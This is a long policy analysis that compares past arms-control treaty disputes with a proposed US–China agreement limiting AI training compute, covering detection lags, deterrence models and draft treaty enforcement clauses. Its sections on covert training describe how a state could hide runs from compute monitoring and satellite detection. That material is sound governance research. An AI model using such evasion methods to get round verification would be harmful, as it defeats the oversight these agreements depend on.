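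The five cases are not independent either. Four of them, the disputes over conventional forces, the INF Treaty, Open Skies and New START, involved Russia and the United States or its allies after 2007. The general decline in relations affected all four, so they are better evidence about that period than about violations in general. Even then, the decline did not determine every outcome, since the agreement on the red box came in the same month that Russia suspended the conventional forces treaty.

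The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that detected cheating usually makes both sides abandon an agreement, although that has been the usual outcome in major disputes between Washington and Moscow since 2007. There is much better support for the other part of the claim, that violators are seldom forced back into compliance. The only clear exception in the table is Iraq, where forcing compliance took an invasion.

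### Which conditions go with which outcome

Governments returned to compliance when the violation was worth little to them and they wanted something else more. The violations had saved the Soviet Union money on a radar and Chinese firms money on foam. The evidence in both cases was also public and hard to deny. A new leader made the Soviet decision easier, but China cut its emissions without a change of leader.

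Koch and colleagues consider differences in stakes and resolve perhaps the most important influence on noncompliance. The idea is persuasive but can become circular if analysts judge how much a state valued its violation by how long the violation lasted. For the radar, Soviet insiders provided separate evidence of that value when they said the site had been chosen on grounds of cost.

Linked benefits can help only if the violator trusts the other side to deliver them. The promise of START persuaded Gorbachev to end the Soviet violation. Iran received sanctions relief under the 2015 nuclear deal but lost it three years later while still complying, which gave other governments a reason to doubt such offers.

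Parties tolerated violations when they expected responding to do them more harm than good. Britain in the 1920s cared more about a stable Germany than about enforcing every clause of the Versailles Treaty, and France did not want to act alone. The United States had little interest in a crisis over the RS-24. Uncertainty about the Soviet biological weapons program made it easier to leave that case unresolved.

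Iraq, the only violator forced to comply, was weak, with no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to fight for it. Limited force was less effective than invasion. Koch and colleagues conclude that the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 was counterproductive, and that the price of the 2003 invasion was "enormous". Threats of occupation made Germany give way for a while in the 1920s but may have increased its resentment of the Treaty of Versailles. No state has tried to disarm Russia or the Soviet Union by force over a treaty violation, which would risk nuclear war.

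Abandonment was most likely when both parties had reasons to leave. It was also easier in agreements between two rivals, because each had accepted limits mainly in exchange for the other's. Treaties with many members could survive a departure. Koch and colleagues argue that bilateral agreements are easier to enforce, but their only example of success is the Krasnoyarsk radar, and the CFC-11 case suggests the opposite.

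Leaving a treaty also harms the state that leaves, though probably too little to deter a great power. Averell Schmidt examined the treaties registered with the United Nations and found that after a state leaves one, the other members ratify 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with it over the next seven years.

A change of leadership can help save a disputed treaty or help end it. Gorbachev's coming to power helped the ABM Treaty survive the radar dispute. Donald Trump's first administration, which was more sceptical of arms control than Obama's, took the United States out of the Iran deal, the INF Treaty and Open Skies within three years.

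The INF dispute had nearly all the conditions that favour abandonment. Russia was too powerful to be forced to comply, its leadership had not changed, and Washington was offering nothing that Moscow wanted more than the missile. Michael Krepon suggested in Arms Control Wonk that Russian generals wanted to recover what Gorbachev had given away in 1987, though he called this speculation. If he was right, the 9M729 mattered far more to Moscow than a radar it had built in a prohibited location to save money.

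## How speed and a lasting lead change the problem for AI agreements

Suppose the United States and China agree to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and one of them secretly exceeds the cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts such a treaty, led by the two countries and verified mainly by tracking chips. Like Russia in the 9M729 dispute, the cheater would hide forbidden work among legal work and probably deny it if accused. But the work might produce an advantage much sooner than a missile programme would, and the other side might have no way to reverse that advantage.

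### A secret training run and a secret missile

Russia could hide what the 9M729 was for, but not that it was flying missiles from a known test range. A state that breaks a compute cap has to hide either its chips or what it does with them, but it has no test flights for others to detect.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines a US–China agreement that bans any training run above a set size unless the state declares it and accepts monitoring. A cheater could build a secret cluster of chips, or split one run among several companies or countries so that no part looked too large. A better training method could also let a state gain a capability the limit was meant to prevent without exceeding the limit.

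A state could also run the forbidden job in a data centre it had declared. This comes closest to what the United States says Russia did when it passed off its long flights as permitted tests. One cluster can serve commercial products, permitted research and military programmes, so a photograph of the building would not show which was running.

Russia took about eight years to move the missile from its first test to an operational base, but a state can start using an AI model soon after training ends. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) guesses that ten times as much computing power gives a lead of one to two years. That figure compares whole countries in an open race, so it is only a rough guide to the lead a cheater would gain from a single forbidden training run. The lead could also grow if the cheater used the new model to speed up its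 own AI research.

The biggest difference is that a government caught cheating on an AI agreement could not prove it had given up what it gained. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors watched crews cut missiles apart. An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which are stored in files. A government that admitted cheating could delete these files in front of inspectors, but nobody could be sure that it had not kept a copy. Its researchers would also remember what they had learned. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking limits on research, many of which deal with organisations and covert projects rather than with chips alone.

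Destroying missiles doesn't erase the knowledge of how to build them either. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) notes that after Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes, it kept the experts it would have needed to restart them. Confiscating chips would limit what a cheater could do with a copied model, because the model is of little use without chips to run it. But Iraq would have had to rebuild its weapons, whereas a state with a hidden copy of a model could use it again as soon as it had enough chips.

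### How soon anyone would notice

The chance of finding a secret cluster depends heavily on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more of those to check. The paper concludes that if dangerous systems come to need less computing power, the ability to find hidden clusters will be the first part of the control system to fail.

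*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the world has about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts. Inspectors could look for unexplained power use, but a state might generate its own power. Some aircraft carriers have reactors that produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, and 100,000 H100s need only about 130 megawatts. The amount of computing chips do per watt also grows about 1.6 times each year. If that rate holds, a site using the same power will do about ten times as much computing five years from now, so a cluster small enough to escape detection by satellite could become far more dangerous.

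Sales records can help track AI chips where satellites can't. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands of the rest, possibly millions, had no known owner. Epoch AI used public sources, so governments with access to company records should do better.

Smuggled chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 was about 3 per cent of the world's stock. Sixty-six sites of 10,000 chips each could hold that many, and each site would be near the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect.

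The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more hopeful. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the group's plan for a US–China agreement, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The group also estimates that a project using the hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The 98.5 per cent figure looks optimistic beside Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, because the plan relies partly on customer records, and smuggled chips are no longer where those records place them.

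These estimates cover how much a state could hide and how long a hidden project would take to become dangerous, but not how soon anyone would find it. Detection could be quick at a declared site. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares an unapproved training run there to a plane trying to take off without the control tower seeing it. The comparison is fair for a data centre where inspectors work alongside the staff, but it doesn't apply to a site that inspectors don't know about.

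*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspections for undeclared clusters will become less effective as developers learn to spread training over many small sites. Whistleblowers could still report an undeclared project, and inspectors could still track chips from owner to owner. How soon a violation was detected would then depend on when an insider talked or someone noticed a gap in the records, and nobody can forecast either with much confidence.

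Detecting a violation would only start the dispute over it. A government that learned of a secret training run from a spy or a hacked network would have to choose, as Washington did over the 9M729 missile, between convincing its allies and protecting its sources. Each month it spent persuading others would add to the detection lag.

### What a five-year delay would allow

The United States left the INF Treaty just over five years after it publicly accused Russia of violating it. AI systems have changed greatly in less time. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, over 250 times as long,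 and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure beyond 16 hours.

METR's January report put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while the UK AI Security Institute later estimated about four months for a stricter version of the measure. At the slower rate, the six months' notice that the INF Treaty required would cover more than one doubling, and a year would cover three, or an eightfold increase. A dispute as long as the one over the 9M729 would cover 15, though it would be rash to assume that the trend will last that long.

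A covert project would probably progress more slowly than this, because it would have fewer chips and would have to hide its staff. If the AI Futures Project is right about the hidden 1.5 per cent, the other side could take five years to respond and still be in time. The margin would be much smaller against a state that secretly used a large share of its declared chips, because that state would have far more computing power from the start.

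Construction may slow a cheater down, but governments control much of the delay. In a financial model published by the Carnegie Endowment in June 2026, the time needed to get a data centre running affected its returns more than energy prices or tax breaks did, and a one-year delay cost more than $500 million over the life of a 100-megawatt American site. Commercial projects often wait for permits and grid connections, but a government in a hurry could waive the permits and connect its own site to the grid first. If it built a large new site, satellite images might reveal it before training started. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as one tool among several for monitoring AI agreements. But a cheater with chips in existing buildings would have no construction to slow it down or reveal it.

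### When a lead can become permanent

In the repeated game, a threat to abandon an agreement deters cheating if δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). That condition assumes the injured side can always end the cheater's advantage by responding. This was a safe assumption for the 9M729, which did not stop the United States from building its own missiles, but it may not hold for AI.

Let q be the chance that the cheater's lead becomes permanent before the other side responds. In that case the cheater goes on receiving T for ever, and otherwise it receives P as before. Cheating is then worth an average of (1 − δ^L)T + δ^L[qT + (1 − q)P] per period. The threat deters if this is no higher than R, which gives:

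δ^L ≥ (T − R)/((1 − q)(T − P))

The table uses the same invented payoffs as the original base case, with T at 5, R at 3, P at 1 and δ at 0.9.

| Chance of a permanent lead (q) | δ^L must be at least | Longest lag at which the threat deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 4 periods |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 1 period |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | None |

When q is 0.4, the threat still works if the response comes after one period, when δ^L is 0.9, but not after two, when δ^L has fallen to 0.81. When q is 0.5, even a lag of one period is too long.

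The chance of a permanent lead should grow with the lag. Suppose this chance is h in each period before the response. The condition then becomes [δ(1 − h)]^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), so the risk has the same effect as making the cheater less patient. The longest tolerable lag falls from six periods to three if h is 10 per cent, and to two if h is 20 per cent.

These figures may still be too favourable, because they are based on a permanent lead being worth the same per period as a temporary one. If a permanent lead were worth 10 per period instead of 5, a q of 0.2 would be enough to make cheating worthwhile at a lag of one period. Penalties can offset some of the incentive to cheat. With q at 0.5 and the original payoffs, a penalty of 2 per period after the response would restore deterrence for lags of up to three periods. But the penalty works only when the cheater has not already won, since a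 state with a decisive lead could probably ignore it.

Nobody knows the value of q. If ten times the computing power puts a country only a year or two ahead, most leads would be temporary, and the cheater would have to keep increasing its advantage. But q could be high if AI systems speed up AI research so much that a small lead grows before a rival can catch up. Daley treats a lasting lead as possible but does not assume it. He points out that if one came within reach, the leading country would have no reason to accept monitoring. A high q can therefore keep countries from making an agreement, as well as lead them to break one.

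### If both governments fear the race itself

A government that expects an unrestrained AI race to end in disaster has much more to lose from cheating. Lawfare argues that a country falling behind might attack the leader before its advantage became permanent, and that both superpowers would probably do better to call off the race and obtain powerful AI at the same time. The AI Frontiers article argues that China would likely have strong reasons to accept an American offer of a mutual slowdown, because rapid AI development could spread access to weapons of mass destruction, put many people out of work and end in a loss of control.

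In the game, this fear lowers P. If both sides arming is worth −5 instead of 1, the threat to abandon the agreement deters violations at lags of up to ten periods when q is 0.4, and up to eight when q is 0.5. The fear may also lower T. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that developers don't yet know how to make AI systems that people could safely trust with great power. A government that believed this would gain less from secretly training a model because it would worry about that model too, whereas Russia had no similar reason to fear its own 9M729 missile.

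But the injured government would also suffer from the race it was threatening to start. If complying while the other side cheats is worth −2 to it, abandoning the agreement would make it worse off by 3 in every period. A cheater that understood this could keep training and dare its rival to respond.

The threat becomes believable again if the injured government thinks falling behind is worse than racing. If complying alone would leave it permanently under a rival's control, it might value that outcome at −8 and the race at −5. Its response would then depend on whether it feared the technology or the other country more. Its officials may disagree about this, and a cheater would have to guess which view would prevail. That uncertainty could deter a cautious government but encourage a reckless one.

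The terms of the agreement also affect how dangerous its collapse would be. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would let both countries keep adding computing power but restrict how they used it. A list of suggestions for further work on the plan relays a criticism by Tom Davidson, who calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because their owners could quickly redirect them to forbidden research if the agreement failed. The chips would help an injured state catch up with a cheater sooner, but they would also make the resulting race faster and harder to stop. Limiting the chips themselves would reduce that danger and be easier to enforce, according to the same list.

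The threat of a penalty would be more credible if imposing it did not restart the race, though proposals differ on what the penalty should be. One idea is that a trailing country could disable the leader's AI by force without starting a full-scale war, but Lawfare notes that experts strongly disagree about whether this is possible.

### Monitoring that gives away too much

Coe and Vaynman explain why states may refuse faster detection, even though it would help when only a short lag is tolerable. In their model, one state could arm and another wants to check that it isn't doing so. The checks must be good enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information, by attacking or arming, than keep the deal.

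Let λ be the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ the chance that monitoring detects the work if it has not yet succeeded. V is the value that the deal saves the two sides, which the monitoring state can use to reward compliance. G is how much better off a cheater would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of one period of work. The deal deters secret arming if:

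δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]V ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its temptation to cheat. A state that can arm quickly has a high λ, so the other side needs a higher τ to deter it. The need to protect secrets sets an upper limit on τ, and no deal is possible if that limit is below the level of monitoring that deterrence requires.

Coe and Vaynman also find that if monitoring revealed only whether each state was complying, the two states could always make a deal, even about a decisive weapon that one could build fast and the other could answer only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the second state would learn of cheating at once and start its response. It would be no worse off than without a deal, since its rival would have armed anyway.

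That result is more encouraging than the game with q, where the injured side keeps complying while the cheater pulls ahead. But it requires near-perfect monitoring that reveals no secrets. It also assumes that complying does not slow a state's response. A country that had shut down its chips and let its AI researchers leave for other work might need much longer to catch up than one that had never joined.

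The history of the INF Treaty supports the theory. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile facilities "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The negotiators settled on less access, which reduced the chance of catching a violation but left a risk that both sides thought was acceptable. At one Soviet plant, the Americans planned to use a sensor that could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

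Iraq shows what can happen when states don't find such a compromise. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and security service partly because he feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. He had reason to worry, since the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

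AI makes the trade-off between transparency and security worse. Coe and Vaynman expect this trade-off to be severe when a capability resembles civilian work and is housed alongside other secrets, and AI in a large data centre may meet both conditions. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also lists the trade-off among the main challenges for AI agreements.

Daley adds that AI will make monitoring more revealing. Even simple reports of chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing system is, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images and hiring data. A government also has to consider what a rival's future AI systems might find in records it hands over today.

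He thinks this could start a vicious circle. A government that fears spying releases less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the first government more afraid of spying. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and that neither came from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

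Daley's proposed remedy is "filterability", which means that inspectors would learn only whether the inspected state was complying, and that state could check what they had collected and kept. The INF missile sensor is an encouraging precedent, but it had to recognise a physical object leaving a factory gate. Daley concedes that nobody has shown such filtering would work for AI data centres against a determined state. He wants governments, laboratories and chip makers to start testing methods before they negotiate, and to measure how much information each method reveals.

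Others are somewhat less worried. Baker thinks that secure ways of inspecting chips would reduce secrecy concerns to a level that states accepted in nuclear arms control, when Washington and Moscow even told each other where their nuclear bases were. These methods still need development. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon argue that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and they expect the same for AI. Their argument fits Daley's account of 1963 and implies that even with better sensors, governments could still disagree over how much doubt to accept.

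An AI agreement would be less able than the INF Treaty to tolerate late detection. Daley writes that a system which catches a forbidden run only after somebody has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He therefore wants checks to continue during training. Those checks would come closest to a laboratory's most valuable secrets, so governments have the strongest reason to refuse the monitoring that would shorten the delay in detection the most.

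## What proposed AI agreements provide for after a violation

Faster detection would help an AI agreement only if its members also had a workable response. People who design such agreements have so far concentrated on the limits and how to verify them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also provides a full treaty text that covers disputes, penalties and withdrawal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how governments might relax or leave such an agreement.

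### The rules in the 2025 draft

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, wrote the 2025 draft to stop anyone building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Members must also keep any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a monitored facility. The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council that governs the agreement, and a technical body would do the monitoring.

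A government that suspects a violation first notifies the accused country, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask the council for a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site. Once the council approves, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, during which officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country must accept up to 20 inspections a year. Unlike inspections under the INF Treaty, these can cover undeclared sites.

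If the council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, or call for sanctions. It can also recommend what the draft calls "protective actions", up to air strikes. The drafters set deadlines of hours and days, hoping governments would wait for a ruling before acting alone. But the article on disputes sets no deadline for the council itself, so a case could still stall there.

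The withdrawal clause copies the INF Treaty's "supreme interests" formula but requires 12 months' notice instead of six. A country that left the INF Treaty could build whatever missiles it liked, but a country that leaves the AI agreement must first hand over its monitored chips and advanced chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. Other countries could still use force against it if it then tried to build superintelligence.

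These terms make leaving much less attractive, but they would also apply to the victim of a violation. If China cheated and the United States decided to leave, as it left the INF Treaty, the United States would have to give up its chips while China, still a member, kept its declared chips. An American government would probably refuse, and the other members would then have to choose between letting it leave with its chips and confronting a nuclear power. The drafters accept that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

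The 2025 draft uses the INF Treaty mainly as a model for verification. It cites the inspectors at missile factory gates as a precedent for monitoring chip plants. It covers the treaty's collapse in a footnote, which says that the United States withdrew over Russian non-compliance and that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty. That date is wrong, because Russia suspended the treaty in 2019 and in 2025 gave up its later moratorium. The footnote also omits the years of fruitless talks, which are the most useful part of the history for designing a dispute procedure.

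### Reputation as the main reason to comply

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, is more pessimistic about enforcement. He imagines that China and the NATO countries agree to limit the computing power used for training, while countries outside the agreement are further behind. A violation might lead to sanctions or a complaint to the UN Security Council, but he expects such measures to put little material pressure on great powers, whose main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations.

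A good reputation matters more to a country that expects to keep trading with others. Finke is unsure whether countries with advanced AI would still gain much from trading with countries without it.

The INF dispute gives further reason for doubt. Russia kept the missile even though NATO blamed it for the treaty's collapse. Cheating harms a government's reputation only if others believe the charge, and many American allies hesitated for more than four years to accept the one against Russia. A government that expected a lasting lead in AI would also need other countries' goodwill less.

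### Shared keys to AI hardware

Finke also describes a more favourable case, in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure. Any signatory could then halt another's AI development by withholding its key. He hopes governments will build such a system but does not rely on it.

The 2025 proposal outlines two ways to do this. American and Chinese officials could agree to install kill switches in their monitored chip clusters, so that either country could permanently shut off the other's chips. Alternatively, manufacturers could build a lock into every new AI chip that let the chip run only while several countries kept renewing its licence. If a country left the agreement, the others could stop renewing the licences for its chips, which would then stop working. Neither system is in the treaty text. One article allows remote deactivation, but it gives control to the council.

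A country that held a key could impose a heavy penalty quickly and without anyone's help. The United States had no such option in the 9M729 dispute. It could not disable a Russian missile, and its most serious threat, to put new missiles in Europe, depended on allies who did not want to host them.

But the locks would affect only the chips that had them, so a cheater would do better to run its secret project on chips that were smuggled, older or made at home. Losing its licensed chips would still hurt its economy, but it could retaliate by shutting off the other side's chips. In a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, each government might be tempted to disable its rival's chips before it lost its own. Licences would be less dangerous than kill switches, because chips could keep running until the current licence expired, and a renewal would make them usable again.

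The technology for monitoring chips remotely isn't ready either. The drafters think current systems probably have security flaws that would let the chips' owners bypass them. A flaw in a kill switch might also let an outsider trigger the switch.

### Rules for sharing evidence

In the INF dispute, the United States withheld data that might have convinced its allies, because publishing it would have shown how it tracked Russian tests. The 2025 draft would create a division of the technical body to receive governments' intelligence and keep it confidential. There is some precedent for this, since the International Atomic Energy Agency has used intelligence from its members to investigate undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea. The draft would also offer whistleblowers secure channels, legal protection and asylum.

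Another clause undermines the arrangement by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. An American agency that submitted evidence of a secret Chinese cluster would therefore be giving that evidence to China. A Chinese engineer who reported the cluster would risk exposure, although the draft separately requires the body to protect informants' identities. Governments would probably keep their best evidence to themselves, as Washington did in the INF dispute.

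Evidence that doesn't come from spying is easier to share. Under START, the United States and Russia exchanged almost all the telemetry from their missile tests. Records from monitors inside declared data centres could be similarly easy to share, because both governments would already know where the data came from. For an undeclared site, the accuser would still have to reveal a secret source or persuade others without revealing it.

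### A neutral fact-finder

The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission could find a violation only if the accused party agreed. The AI draft's technical body could inspect sites, compile evidence and hold closed expert sessions. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) also argues for limits on frontier AI development that independent auditors could check.

In the 2025 draft, however, the United States and China, the two countries most likely to accuse each other, would control the process. A challenge inspection requires a consensus of the council, and the article on inspections makes no exception for a member under suspicion. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. The accused country must also approve the inspectors.

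The drafters modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty has almost the opposite voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. An AI agreement could adopt that rule, but the United States and China might then refuse to join. The drafters gave the two countries control because no AI agreement would work without them, and the drafters expect each country to insist on verifying compliance for itself.

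Even a neutral inspector cannot enforce its findings, as the North Korean case showed, but a neutral finding against Russia in 2014 would have given hesitant allies more to rely on than the US government's word.

### Consequences fixed in advance

The United States imposed no export sanctions over the 9M729 until four and a half years after its first complaint. If governments agree on penalties beforehand, a potential cheater knows what it stands to lose, and the injured side can respond without a long debate. The 2025 draft only partly does this. It lists measures the council "can" take, so members would still have to argue about which to use after a violation.

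One rule comes closer to an automatic consequence by requiring owners to switch off a facility's chips if the technical body cannot be confident that they are doing only permitted work. The accuser would not have to prove a violation first. In the INF dispute, the burden of proof was on the accuser, and Russia kept its missile while the two governments argued over the evidence.

Such a rule could punish people who have done nothing wrong. A faulty sensor or an unfamiliar program could shut down a data centre that hospitals and businesses rely on, and the host country's government would suspect a pretext. The owner might accept a mistaken shutdown more readily if it was short and the agreement provided compensation. Penalties that need the approval of the UN Security Council could instead leave violators unpunished, because the United States and China could each veto a penalty against itself.

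### Responses short of leaving

The United States never found a penalty within the INF Treaty strong enough to make Russia comply, and its withdrawal freed Russia to deploy the missile openly. Under the 2025 draft, the council could add inspectors, restrict how a violator used its chips or take some of them away, while all the other limits stayed in force. If the chips were licensed, the other members could also refuse to renew a share of the violator's licences, and increase that share if the violator did not comply.

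These measures would suit a company that exceeded the limit by accident, or a government that had been slow to declare a data centre. They would work less well against a government that had deliberately trained a forbidden model. It could hide a copy of the model and might accept losing some chips in order to keep it. A rival that had obeyed the rules would then be behind. The agreement could let the rival catch up by temporarily raising its limit, but then a second country would be building the kind of system the agreement is meant to prevent.

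The draft also allows a member with credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence to hack the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, after trying sanctions and diplomacy if there is time. The other members promise not to retaliate. The drafters spell this out because they think clear threats deter better, whereas Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, told the podcaster Liron Shapira that "certain things don't have to be said". An attack could escalate whether or not the threat was stated beforehand. The council can review an attack but doesn't have to approve it first, and the invasion of Iraq in 2003 showed how wrong an attacker's evidence can be. If the target were in China or the United States, a nuclear power would have to decide within hours whether the strike was the start of a wider war, and it would be unlikely to feel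 bound by a promise not to retaliate. The drafters cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 as a precedent, but Koch and colleagues judged it counterproductive.

### How much notice to require

The INF Treaty's notice period restrained neither side, because the United States suspended its obligations on the same day that it gave notice.

Finke recommends that an AI agreement require four months' notice of withdrawal. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has been far behind but obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. The signatories should be free to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest plan for one that draws about a gigawatt allows twelve. Finke bases his recommendation on the shorter time. In a set of 86 international agreements,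 most require longer notice, and four months falls at the 28th percentile.

His figure depends on construction times staying about the same. He also assumes that the signatories cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's expansion, though good chip monitoring might let them do so.

Four months could still be too long if the threat came from a cheating member, which might already have its chips and buildings. Finke puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If China cheated on a large scale, the United States could lose that lead during the 12 months that the 2025 draft requires it to keep complying. The draft sets that period to give inspectors enough time to make sure that a departing country can no longer build dangerous AI.

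Governments may not accept such terms. Finke thinks they want a plausible way out in case their view of AI changes, and that an agreement that leaves them too little freedom makes violations more likely. One compromise would be to require long notice from a country that leaves for its own reasons, but let an injured country suspend the limits quickly after a neutral finding of material breach. The drawback is that a quick suspension could quickly restart the race.

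### Doubts about any enforceable agreement

Jeremie Harris and his brother Edouard interviewed leading arms-control negotiators for their 2026 post, *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. Jeremie told Shapira that a treaty was a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. The brothers expect Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate directly after an AI disaster, which Jeremie illustrated with a hypothetical month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. Even then, he said, the United States would need to make sure that China had stopped, and it lacks the technology to verify this with confidence. The brothers want Washington to prepare ways of enforcing a deal before it needs one.

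Jiang Tianjiao, a Chinese expert at Fudan University, likewise said that agreement on concrete steps "might also need some accident or crisis", according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, an Economist article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

The two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs is a serious obstacle, but presidents can make other kinds of agreement without that vote. Barack Obama did so with Iran in 2015, and his successor abandoned the deal three years later. The INF Treaty also collapsed, even though the Senate had approved it. The lack of verification technology is a bigger problem because it would weaken any kind of agreement. Leaders negotiating in the weeks after a catastrophe would also have little time to work out what should happen if somebody cheated.

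An article from NIPP, an American defence think tank, claims that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. The article argues that American companies would mostly obey the rules because they are backed by law, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its members did not. The difference between the two legal systems is a fair concern and a good reason not to rely on either government's word.

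The claim about Chinese intentions fits badly with the US-China AI talks in Geneva in 2024, because a government that hoped to exploit an agreement would presumably have shown more interest in making one. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that China naturally saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap".

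Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation in Geneva, agreed that China had sought an advantage. But in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he said that some Chinese researchers now took the risks more seriously and that China's leaders were speaking about them more openly.

Other sceptics would prefer an arrangement with no enforceable terms. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports continuous talks and voluntary norms but urges American negotiators to avoid binding commitments and verifiable metrics "at all costs", for fear that the United States would hold back while China did not. Without verifiable metrics, though, the United States would find it harder to tell whether China was holding back.

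Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful, arguing in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. But each might still do best by cheating while the other complied, as in the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have one substantive agreement on AI, reached in Peru in November 2024, to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. They held no official talks on AI after that until at least mid-September 2026, although Trump and Xi had agreed in May to restart them. Hindustan Times reports that American officials wanted a joint working group of technical experts with authority to negotiate before Xi visited Washington. After long delays, AI was instead included as one item in a meeting on trade.

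On 25 September, after the summit, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits either country's AI, so inspectors have nothing to verify and the parties have no rule to enforce. The channel could still help early in a dispute, when one government wants a quick explanation from the other.

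Even a productive exchange in November would have been an early step. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* projects that the process will take at least one to two years and produce a layered set of arrangements rather than a single arms-control treaty. It also describes a practical obstacle in both countries, since China has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI and the American evaluation process is voluntary and incomplete. Both governments are poorly placed to evaluate each other's systems because neither can yet do so with authority for its own companies.

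Some researchers would begin with AI and nuclear weapons, a subject on which China and the United States have already agreed. In November 2026 Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* announced a project to find measures on this subject that both governments might accept. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks such measures may have more potential than agreements on other uses of AI. It doubts that governments can rebuild the old treaty-based approach to nuclear risks now that there are three major nuclear powers.

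The 2025 draft also describes a hypothetical six-stage path to a full agreement, starting with small steps. The second stage includes secure communication channels, the third includes negotiations on a training limit and tests of how to verify it, and the rules on violations take effect only in the fourth.
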